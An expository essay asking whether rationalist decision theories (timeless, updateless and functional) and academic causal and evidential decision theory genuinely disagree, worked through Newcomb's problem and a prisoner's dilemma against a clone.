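# Rationalist and academic decision theory: a real disagreement or a difference in framing?

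## The two traditions and how to test whether they disagree

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires should choose among her options. Philosophers, economists and statisticians agree on most of it. Philosophers disagree about a small group of puzzles in which something other than ordinary cause and effect connects the agent's choice to the rest of the world. For example, someone may have reliably predicted what she will choose, or there may be a duplicate of her who reasons just as she does.

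Academics who work on these puzzles mostly defend one of two theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). A second tradition developed outside universities, on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has studied the theory of safe artificial intelligence. Its writers, usually called rationalists, rejected both theories and built their own: timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT). Each camp finds some of the other's advice absurd, which suggests that they disagree, but they could also be answering different questions, one about what a person should do next and the other about how a well-designed agent would work.

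### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

Suppose an agent is leaving home on a morning when it may rain. Her two possible acts are carrying an umbrella and leaving it at home, and the two relevant states of the world are rain and no rain. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as walking home wet, and a utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. She thinks rain is 30 per cent likely, and she assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 0 to a wet walk and 8 to any walk with an umbrella. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Carrying it has an expected utility of 8, so she carries it.

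In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} P_a(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where *s* runs over the states, *u(a,s)* is the utility of the outcome that *a* yields in *s*, and *P<sub>a</sub>(s)* is the probability of *s* on the supposition that the agent does *a*. With the umbrella the subscript makes no difference, because carrying one neither brings rain nor signals it. In the puzzles it makes all the difference. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes EDT, CDT and FDT in a single notation (he is a CDT man himself), and in that notation the three theories share this sum and part ways only over what the agent supposes.

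EDT treats the supposition as a piece of news. Richard Jeffrey set the theory out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and its formula uses plain conditional probability, the probability of *s* given that the agent does *a*:

$$EU_{\mathrm{EDT}}(a)=\sum_{s} P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

An act scores well on this rule if learning that one had done it would be good news.

CDT treats the supposition as a change to the world. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) weighted each state by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do *a*, *s* would hold". David Lewis (1981) gave a version in terms of what he called dependency hypotheses, and James Joyce supplied general foundations in a book of 1999. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states the rule as

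$$EU_{\mathrm{CDT}}(a)=\sum_{K} P(K)\,u(a,K)$$

where each *K* is a dependency hypothesis, a complete specification of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. Note that *P(K)* contains no *a*. The agent has one set of probabilities for how the world hangs together, and she scores every act with that same set, whatever the act might indicate about the world.

A small example from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, brings out the gap. An agent may pick up a one-dollar bill or a hundred-dollar bill, but not both. Given that she picks up the single dollar, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying a thousand dollars for one-dollar bills. So the news that she took it might be rather good. Yet if she were to take it on an ordinary day, she would simply be ninety-nine dollars poorer. (A defender of EDT will answer that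 the agent knows her own reasons and should condition on those too, which closes a good part of the gap.)

### The theories from LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, started LessWrong in February 2009, according to the online *Timeline of decision theory*. By that summer its members were discussing a "timeless" decision theory that he had not yet published. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on the forum, thought it was unlikely to appear soon, so on 13 August he posted his own synthesis, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The theory in that post was later named "updateless decision theory".

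Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program *S* that must turn an input *X*, which holds all its memories and sensory data, into an output *Y*. If *S* returns *Y*, every program that calls *S* on *X* receives *Y*. The choice also fixes the behaviour of any program that calls different code logically equivalent to *S*. Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program that contains *S*, perhaps in many places, and has *S* pick the output that makes the whole run go best.

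Two features here have no counterpart in the academic formulas. The chooser is an abstract program rather than any one of the machines that run it, and the program never updates its probabilities. When it receives *X*, it still considers the possible universes in which *X* never turns up, unless its output makes no difference in them.

In the version of 2009, *S* chose an output for each input separately. That can go wrong if two copies receive different inputs and profit only by giving different outputs, because settling one output leaves the other open. In February 2010 Dai repaired this by having the program choose its whole strategy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the repaired rule in symbols:

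$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E),\qquad f^{*}=\arg\max_{f} EU(f),\qquad \text{output } f^{*}(X)$$

Here *f* is a policy, a table that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. *E* is one possible history of everything the agent cares about, and *U(E)* is its utility. *M(f,E)* is the probability of *E* on the supposition that the agent's algorithm implements *f*. How to obtain *M* is an open problem. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that somehow judges what would follow if a program returned a given output. The sum does not include the actual input *X*. The agent finds the best policy, *f\**, using the probabilities it had before observing anything (its prior), and only then looks up the output that *f\** assigns to *X*.

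The next year, Yudkowsky published his own theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). It starts from the causal diagrams that CDT can use and adds nodes for abstract computations, so that two physical systems running the same computation depend on the same node. The computation calculates the expected utility of the universe conditional on each output it might return, then returns the output for which it is highest. Yudkowsky put off a full formal statement. In his theory, unlike Dai's, the agent first updates on her observations and then chooses for the situation she is in.

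At MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, singled out two insights from this work as worth pursuing. One was the selection of whole policies. The other was the logical counterfactual, a judgement about what would be the case if an algorithm returned something other than what it does return. Two years later Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as a full rival to the academic theories. They wrote the rule in the same style as a version of CDT, which makes the comparison easy:

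$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

*A* is the set of available acts, *V* is the utility of the outcome, and 𝔼 is the expected value under the agent's probabilities *P*. *G* is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed, the value of the variable OBS. The operator *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph and leaves the rest unchanged. In the first formula the agent sets ACT, her physical act. In the second she sets the variable whose name contains the underlined terms. In her model, that variable represents the output of her own decision function given *P*,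 *G* and *x*.

Everything that depends on that output then changes with it, including the behaviour of any other system that computes the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but if you have seen one you can be fairly sure of the other. Subjunctive dependence has the role in their theory that causal dependence has in CDT. But the agent must suppose that a function returns a value it does not return, which is a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do that.

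The two formulas also use the observation *x* differently. A CDT agent updates on *x*, while the FDT formula uses it only to identify which output is in question, without changing the probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that in their preferred version the agent ranks policies rather than single acts, which makes FDT very close to UDT.

### The academic reception

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his report on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, but he does not count that as grounds for rejection, since published arguments rarely convince him. He faulted the paper instead for being unclear in places, getting its rivals partly wrong and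 misjudging its place in the literature, though he thought it made a significant point. It did not mention David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, two proposals from academic philosophy that FDT closely resembles.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought FDT into an academic journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, and presented new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and many readers assumed he had come to accept FDT.

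In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog originally wrote that functional decision theory (FDT) had only one academic adherent, Levinstein. Bentham's Bulldog then corrected the text to say that Levinstein does not accept the theory and that the number is probably zero. At least one author with publications in the field has since asked to be counted as an adherent, though of a reworked version that avoids counterpossibles.

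Whether the figure is zero or one, it is good evidence that specialists who encounter FDT don't adopt it, but much weaker evidence that they disagree with rationalists about what anyone should do. Bentham's Bulldog makes two complaints. The first is that FDT gives terrible advice to a person facing a choice. The second is that something like FDT may well describe which dispositions are beneficial to have, but that decision theory is not about this. If the second were the only complaint, the experts' near-unanimity would be about which question counts as decision theory.

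### Where the theories could differ

Three of the possible differences can be read off the formulas.

| Theory | What the agent ranks | Probabilities used | What she supposes of each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Acts | Updated on her observations | That she does it, taken as news |
| CDT | Acts | Updated on her observations | That she does it, taken as an intervention |
| FDT (formula of 2017) | Acts, as outputs of a function | Not updated; observations select the output in question | That the function returns it, wherever anything computes that function |
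| UDT | Policies | Prior | That her algorithm implements it |

These can vary independently. Bentham's Bulldog describes an "updateless EDT", on which the agent still ranks acts by how good they would be as news, but from the standpoint of the start of time. A CDT agent could likewise rank whole policies. So when two theories disagree about a case, it takes some work to find which column explains the disagreement.

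A purely verbal muddle could most easily arise in the last column. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares waver between two accounts of their theory. In some places they seem to consider what would happen if the agent did *a*, exactly as CDT does, but to give a different answer. FDT would then be a special case of CDT as Gibbard and Harper understood it, combined with an odd view of English conditionals. In other places they consider what would happen if FDT recommended *a*. Schwarz advises them to keep only this second account, which is the one their formula expresses. On that account, FDT and CDT do not contradict each other about any "if" sentence, because they start from different "if" clauses.

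Two theories that assess different things can both be right. Philosophers call the thing a theory assesses its evaluative focal point. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal *agent* as the one with the best policy. An academic can accept that an agent with that policy would do best and still deny that each act the policy prescribes is the best act.

The remaining difference is over who the agent is, which no symbol in the formulas for EDT and CDT represents. The formulas assume an agent with probabilities, utilities and options, and the natural reading is that this agent is a time-slice, a person at the moment of choice. Writers in the rationalist tradition are more explicit. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes agents as "instantiations of a particular decision algorithm". MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) advises choosing the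 output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* goes further and says, "You're all your copies at once."

The other differences between the two traditions might follow from what each takes "you" to mean. If "you" means a woman in a room, she doesn't control what her duplicate does in the next room, but if it means the algorithm they both run, the duplicate's act is as much yours as the woman's is. This is only a possible explanation, because a woman who is sure that she is only this body can still wonder whether to follow the policy she would have chosen yesterday.

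### A test for verbal disputes

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers says that a dispute over a sentence is verbal, roughly, when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means and the dispute arises wholly from that. His test is to ban the suspect expression and see whether the parties can still find something to disagree about that was part of the original dispute. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people dispute whether the man has gone round the squirrel. Once "go round" is banned, they have nothing left to disagree about, because they agree on where the man, tree and squirrel were at each moment.

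Chalmers recognises that the method has a limit. Some concepts may be so basic that they can't be expressed in other words, in which case failing to restate the dispute without them proves little. Normative concepts such as "ought" are candidates, and "rational" is close enough in meaning to "ought" that the limit may apply to it too.

Different outputs from two algorithms amount to a disagreement only if both answer the same question. A program that finds the shortest route to the airport and one that finds the cheapest can return different routes without there being any disagreement. Yudkowsky wrote that the split between the two academic theories "goes deeper than a verbal disagreement" because each side has a formal algorithm and the algorithms choose differently. That difference alone doesn't settle the matter, because the algorithms may be answering different questions.

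A test for the decision problems therefore needs three steps.

A test of whether the two traditions disagree should first fix the agent's beliefs and desires. Schwarz shows why with a case in which a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone who can buy him off permanently for one dollar. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely attract blackmailers, while CDT recommends paying. But a proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in also refuses. Her choice matches the FDT agent's only because of what she wants, so the match doesn't show that the theories agree. A difference in choices caused by different desires would be just as uninformative. The same applies to beliefs, especially about how a predictor works.

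The next step is to drop the word "rational" and restate each view in the other side's vocabulary. In rationalist terms, CDT requires the agent to choose for this instance alone and to treat what every other instance does as settled. In academic terms, FDT requires her to score an act by supposing, in Schwarz's wording, that FDT outputs that act in this problem. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a more ambitious translation, which treats the rationalist recommendations as a kind of cooperation with one's past self. This keeps all the recommendations and drops only the claim that they belong to decision theory.

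The next step is to check whether the two sides still recommend different acts to the same agent at the same moment. If they do not, the difference was one of framing. It was also one of framing if the acts differ only because one side was answering a different question, such as which agent to build or which promise to make beforehand, and each side accepts the other's answer to that question. If both sides are advising the person now facing the options, and one recommends taking an option that the other recommends leaving, the disagreement is real, and the remaining task is to find which of the four differences produces it. Comparing acts also helps with Chalmers's worry about basic concepts, because one can always split "rational" into two senses and let both parties be right, but the agent cannot both pay the blackmailer and refuse.

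It would be simpler to ask who ends up richer, and rationalists often do. But Schwarz points out that the answer depends on how one measures. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better; across whole lives, those known to refuse may do better, because they face fewer blackmailers. Observation does not decide the matter either. Yudkowsky himself calls EDT, CDT and TDT "eternally unfalsifiable", since what the agent sees after acting bears out each theory's forecast for the act she performed. The theories differ over the acts she did not perform. (He still claims an advantage for TDT, whose forecasts hold up if the agent tries the other act once out of curiosity.)

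Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT, as it stands, makes no recommendation in any decision problem, because nobody has said what would follow if a function returned a value that it does not in fact return. If that is right, the formula itself cannot conflict with CDT or EDT. But FDT's defenders have published firm recommendations based on it, and the test has to compare those with the verdicts of CDT and EDT.

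## Newcomb's problem: what would happen if you took one box

Newcomb's problem is the puzzle that first divided decision theorists, and many later puzzles are variations on it. The physicist William Newcomb thought of it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. He put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Nobody will touch the boxes until she chooses.

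In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has got 99 per cent of similar past forecasts right. The agent knows all this. For simplicity, suppose that she wants only money and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her.

### Three calculations

An EDT agent asks how much money she should expect on learning that she had taken one box, or two. Given that she takes only box B, the probability that it is full is 0.99. Given that she takes both, it is 0.01. So

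$$EU_{\mathrm{EDT}}(\text{one box})=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 0=990{,}000$$

$$EU_{\mathrm{EDT}}(\text{two boxes})=0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000$$

She takes one box, and by an enormous margin. The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good, either. With these prizes, one-boxing comes out ahead as soon as his accuracy passes 50.05 per cent, which is barely better than tossing a coin. (There are refinements of EDT that take both boxes, but the standard version takes one.)

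A CDT agent starts from the fact that nothing she does now can alter what is in box B. Let *p* be her probability that the million is there. She uses the same *p* for both acts:

$$EU_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$EU_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{two boxes})=1{,}001{,}000\,p+1{,}000\,(1-p)=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$$

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whatever *p* is. An agent who reasons this way is easy to predict, so she will usually find box B empty. She can work that out before she opens it, but knowing it doesn't change the comparison.

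FDT produces the same figures as EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, but for a different reason. In the agent's model, one arrow runs from the output of her decision function to her act, and another runs to the prediction, because the predictor made his forecast by modelling how she decides. If she sets the output to "one box", she takes only box B, and the probability that it is full becomes 0.99. If she sets it to "two boxes", she takes both, and that probability drops to 0.01.

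Everything depends on the arrow to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares justify it by saying that the agent has, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind. The predictor's model need not be built as she is, any more than two calculators need the same circuits to agree about a sum, but it must represent her decision accurately. (A predictor who went by her nationality alone would be another matter.)

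An FDT agent who knows that she will take only box B does not reach for box A as well, even though she is 99 per cent sure that the million is already in box B. On FDT, to imagine reaching for box A is to imagine that her decision function returns "two boxes", and in that scenario the predictor has predicted this. She never compares the two acts while holding her present confidence about box B fixed, as a CDT agent does.

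### One-boxers in philosophy departments

Rationalists did not invent one-boxing. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers, whose test for verbal disputes appeared above, surveyed academic philosophers for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39 per cent of the 1,071 who gave an answer on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two boxes, and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards one. Most of the others were undecided or held some other view. (A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.)

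Decision theorists are much less evenly divided. The LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73 per cent of them chose two boxes and 21 per cent one, though with only 48 respondents this is roughly 35 people against 10. Outside philosophy, opinion seems to lean towards one box. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises a collection of polls by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, in which most groups other than professional philosophers leaned that way but were split almost evenly.

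*The philosopher's paradox* lists members of this minority who have defended one-boxing in print since 1972, including Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, Michael Dummett, Terence Horgan, Huw Price and Wolfgang Spohn. A philosopher who dismisses FDT because it gives up $1,000 must therefore dismiss the position of many other philosophers too.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Imagine that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play the game, and that the predictor is right about 99 people in each group.

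| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Box B full | 99 people, $1,000,000 each | 1 person, $1,001,000 |
| Box B empty | 1 person, $0 | 99 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. *Newcomb University*, a comic philosophical dialogue, quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version of this point, that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us.

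David Lewis, a two-boxer, answered in his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was almost always no million to be had. They could get $1,000 or nothing, and they got $1,000. Lewis said the predictor had reserved the million for people he expected to be irrational.

The first two rows of the table both support Lewis, because in each a two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than a one-boxer. The one-boxers win on average only because nearly all of them are in the first row. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and arithmetic can't settle whether the rows or the averages should guide a choice. James Joyce drew the corresponding distinction about envy in his 1999 book. A two-boxer can wish she were the type of person for whom the predictor fills the box without wishing she had made that person's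 choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad decision rule. They describe "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could enrich only the followers of this rule, but that would teach us nothing about how to choose. They say Newcomb's predictor is different because he responds only to the decision he expects, however the agent reaches it, so anyone can earn the million by predictably taking one box. They call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

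Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of a fair game, one whose payoffs depend only on what the player does, is loose. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. This game meets the definition, yet an FDT agent always loses it and a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is unfair to FDT, but they have no general principle that would exclude it.

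Schwarz objects to the word "depends" in the definition of a fair problem. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often outperform FDT. If it means that the outcome would be different if the agent behaved differently, a defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because what the agent gets also depends on the contents of an opaque box, which are wholly outside her control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

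The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), makes a similar complaint about "utility". Defenders of CDT already believe that two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Since the theories calculate expected utility differently, each does best by its own calculation, and claiming that FDT gets the most utility assumes the point at issue. Abram Demski, a decision theorist in the MIRI tradition, replied to MacAskill by specifying a measure, the expected utility of a policy according to the prior for the problem. This measure is clear and favors one-boxing, but it is also the measure that defines UDT, and someone who thinks an act should be judged by its effects will see no reason to adopt it.

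I think the one-boxers' argument survives in a reduced form. Defenders of FDT don't have to claim that the predictor merely happens to like one-boxing.

If the predictor instead filled box B only for people he expected to take both boxes, FDT would recommend taking both, as EDT and CDT would. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* counts this in FDT's favour, because FDT stops recommending one-boxing when it is plainly a bad idea. Alphabetical decision theory's recommendation would not change. So the averages in the table are good evidence that a one-boxing decision procedure pays in a world with predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem.

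A two-boxer can accept that evidence. A CDT agent who could bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes his forecast would do so, because binding herself then causes him to fill the box. Academics have also considered which dispositions are best. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem* describes an essay in which Greene proposes a "success-first" approach, which ranks decision theories by how well they bring about what is of ultimate value. When applied to people's dispositions to choose, this approach favours one-boxing. But the two-boxer denies that the best disposition to have had yesterday settles what to do now that the boxes are on the table.

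### Two meanings of "if"

A one-boxer says, "If I took only box B, I would get a million." A two-boxer says, "If you took only box B, you would get $1,000 less than by taking both." They may mean different things by "if", in which case both could be right. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to suggesting this. They write EDT, CDT and FDT with the same arrow, which stands for "if I did this, that would follow", and present the three theories as rival interpretations of it.

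English allows two readings of a claim about what would happen if someone did something. In an example Lewis discussed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. The first, ordinary reading holds the past fixed and changes only what Jim does. The second, which philosophers call "backtracking", infers from Jim's request that the past was different.

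Horgan applied the distinction to Newcomb's problem in 1981. On the ordinary reading, we hold the contents of box B fixed when we suppose a different choice, so the agent does better by taking both boxes. On a backtracking reading, we instead hold the predictor's success fixed and let his forecast change with the choice, which favors one-boxing. Horgan argued for acting on the backtracking conditional because the agent is almost certain that the predictor forecast her choice correctly. In a 1985 paper, he called the result a stalemate, because each side's case for its preferred conditional already relies on that conditional.

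The same distinction lies behind Schwarz's complaint that FDT sometimes reads like CDT with an odd view of English conditionals. He objects that in Newcomb's problem the box is ordinary, the predictor has been wrong before, and nothing you do affects what is inside. He adds that the wealth of one-boxers is no evidence about what an English sentence means. He grants that Horgan's reading can become available when the predictor is highly reliable, but says the ordinary reading is much more prominent when the predictor is less reliable.

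We can test this diagnosis by supposing that the predictor is right only 60 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone would then say, "If I took only box B, it would be full." Yet under EDT, taking one box is still worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $401,000. The same is true under FDT if the predictor's forecasts come from a rough model of the agent's decision. If one-boxers were only following the backtracking sense of "if", their advice should weaken as that sense becomes less natural. It doesn't, so their advice can't rest on usage.

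Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument for their conditional, one that doesn't depend on English usage. It assumes a perfect predictor. A CDT agent who has just taken both boxes and received $1,000 will say that she would have left with nothing if she had taken one. That could happen only if the perfect predictor had made a mistake, and she imagines such a mistake only when weighing her own choice. A two-boxer can reply that to isolate the effects of an act, we have to imagine a different act while holding fixed whatever it doesn't influence, and accept that the resulting world may be very strange. Here the two sides understand each other's "if" but disagree about which imaginary world is a good guide to action.

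Academic defenders of CDT disagree about how much the conditional matters. Hedden, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), argues that one should judge an act by what would probably happen if one did it, and that this theory is different from CDT proper and better than it. An act can cause an outcome without making a difference to it. If two people press a lift button at the same instant, each press may cause the lift to come, though it would have come without that press. Gallow disagrees in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. The earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation, and the causal vocabulary came later.

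If Gallow is right about the history, the label "causal" doesn't rule out Horgan's one-boxing. A two-boxer has to explain why deliberation calls for conditionals that hold the past fixed. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) takes on a closely related task, defending CDT against apparent failures in deterministic worlds by separating the counterfactuals that are relevant to deliberation from others. That is a claim about how to decide, so definitions alone could not confirm it.

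Spohn (2012) defends one-boxing without entering the dispute about "if". He keeps CDT's concern with causes but asks the agent to include her own decision in the causal picture. Her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act, and the predictor bases the forecast on those same states, so they are a common cause of the act and the contents of the box. An agent who evaluates her options at the level of those states, instead of the bodily movement, will take one box. His diagram has the same shape as the FDT diagram, but it has a person's physical states where Yudkowsky and Soares put a mathematical function, so the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. A traditional two-boxer will answer that whatever the predictor examined is now in the past and no longer hers to choose. Spohn and the two-boxer can agree about every conditional and every cause but still disagree about what she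 is deciding.

### The same agent in front of the same boxes

The semantic reading explains much of the argument about what "would" happen as a verbal dispute. If the two conditionals have different names, both sides can accept that each is true in its own sense, and they can check each other's calculations. They already agree that the contents of box B are settled, that most one-boxers find a million, and that it would have been worth paying last week to bind oneself to one-boxing.

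Fixing the agent's beliefs and desires shows whether any disagreement remains. Suppose she wants only money and will never play again. She believes that the predictor worked from a model of her reasoning and is 99 per cent reliable, and she thinks there is an even chance that box B is full. The even chance is stipulated because a committed follower of FDT would normally expect box B to be full, while a committed follower of CDT would expect it to be empty. Those beliefs don't produce the different choices, however, because CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the probability that box B is full, and FDT never uses that probability in its comparison.

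The two sides still give conflicting advice when they avoid the words "if" and "rational". The two-boxer tells the person choosing to keep the chance of a full box the same when she compares the options, and so to take the $1,000 as well. The one-boxer tells her to let that chance vary with her choice, and so to leave the $1,000.

The two sides might still be answering different questions. Another commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes that CDT identifies the best act in a particular situation, while FDT and UDT identify the best algorithm across all situations. Someone who accepts FDT only in that sense does not disagree with a two-boxer about what this agent should do. But Yudkowsky and Soares also apply FDT to the particular act, so their disagreement with CDT is real. They write that "it is the action itself that matters" and advise the person standing at the boxes to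 take only one.

The disagreement is also old, and it doesn't require an unusual view of the agent. EDT ranks acts, just as CDT does, and updates on the same observations. An EDT agent can believe that she is a single person at a single moment, with no copy of her in anyone's mind, and still take only box B.

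## A prisoner's dilemma against a copy: is the agent a person or an algorithm?

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two people each do what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if both had chosen otherwise. In the twin version, the other prisoner is an exact copy of the agent. One can doubt that the predictor's mind in Newcomb's problem contains anything like such a copy, but here the copy is part of the setup. This makes the twin version the clearest case for the idea that the two traditions disagree about whether the agent is a person or an algorithm.

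Schwarz tells it as follows. The police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each goes to prison for five years. If both stay silent, each serves one year for obstructing justice. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Twinky's own sentence therefore depends on both choices:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
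|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 year | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 0 years | 5 years |

Twinky serves less time if she confesses, whatever the clone does, so confessing is what game theorists call a dominant act. The clone's position is the same, so a double confession is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither prisoner could gain by changing her own choice alone. Each then serves five years, when each could have served one if neither had confessed.

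### One diagram and two places to intervene

Suppose the prisoners are deterministic, so the same reasoning on the same inputs always leads to the same choice, and their cells look and sound exactly alike. A diagram of their situation needs four points. The top point is the output of the computation that both women carry out, either "confess" or "stay silent". Arrows run from it to Twinky's act and to the clone's act, and from each act to Twinky's prison sentence. No arrow joins the two acts, because the prisoners cannot communicate.

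As Yudkowsky and Soares formulate them, CDT and FDT both apply Pearl's *do* operator to a diagram like this. They differ in which variable the agent sets.

A CDT agent sets her act. This cuts the arrow that leads into the act from the computation, so her opinion about the clone stays as it was. Let *q* be her probability that the clone stays silent. Her expected years in prison are

$$\text{confess: } 0\cdot q+5(1-q)=5-5q$$

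$$\text{stay silent: } 1\cdot q+10(1-q)=10-9q$$

Staying silent adds 5 − 4*q* years to her sentence. That is at least one year, even if she is sure the clone will stay silent, so she confesses.

An FDT agent sets the output of the computation. Both arrows below it stay in place, and the two prisoners move together:

$$\text{confess: } 5\qquad\text{stay silent: } 1$$

She stays silent.

Silence can still be the better choice if the clone is imperfect. If she follows the output with probability *r* and otherwise does the opposite, Twinky expects 5*r* years in prison when the output is "confess" and 10 − 9*r* when it is "stay silent". Silence is better when *r* is above five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent. If *r* is 90 per cent, Twinky expects 1.9 years for silence and 4.5 for confessing.

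The prisoners, the sentences, Twinky's desires and the procedure are the same in both calculations, which differ only in where in the diagram she is supposed to act. This is the strongest evidence for what might be called the identification thesis, the view that the two traditions give different advice because academics take the agent to be a person at a moment, while rationalists take her to be an algorithm. Some diagrams that MIRI published for Newcomb's problem fit the thesis well. The FDT version has a node for the agent's decision function, which a rationalist counts as the decision. In the CDT version that node is labelled "Predisposition", and a defender of CDT counts it as part of the background.

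Defenders of CDT accept the arithmetic that favours silence. If a programmer were installing the same program in both prisoners and wanted to shorten Twinky's sentence, these defenders would advise the programmer to install one that stays silent, since that choice would cause both prisoners' acts. But they deny that Twinky is in the programmer's position.

### Who is choosing

Rationalists have stated the identification of agent with algorithm in more than one way. In the abstract of his main paper, Yudkowsky writes of computational processes and says that TDT "represents the decisionmaker as such a process". In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai likewise has the reader imagine being a program. But Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is more cautious, advising you to choose "as though controlling the logical output" of the abstract computation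 you implement. A person who implements a computation isn't obviously identical to it, and "as though" stops short of claiming that anyone really controls its output.

One reason to think of the agent as an algorithm, rather than as the whole group of its instances, is that a choice can determine which instances exist. Suppose the authorities had decided to clone Twinky only if they forecast that she would stay silent. If the algorithm returns "confess", there is probably nobody in the next cell, and it makes little sense to describe two prisoners as deciding together. We can treat the algorithm as the chooser whether or not the clone exists.

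If the agent is an algorithm, it is hard to say which one, because we can divide any physical object into a program and its data in a great many ways. At one extreme, the program is the laws of physics and the data is an arrangement of particles, so Twinky, her clone and the jailer all run the same program. At the other extreme, every complete physical state is its own program, so a speck of dust on Twinky's sleeve is enough to make her program different from her clone's. Someone who tries to choose on behalf of "her program" might therefore be choosing for everything that exists or only for herself.

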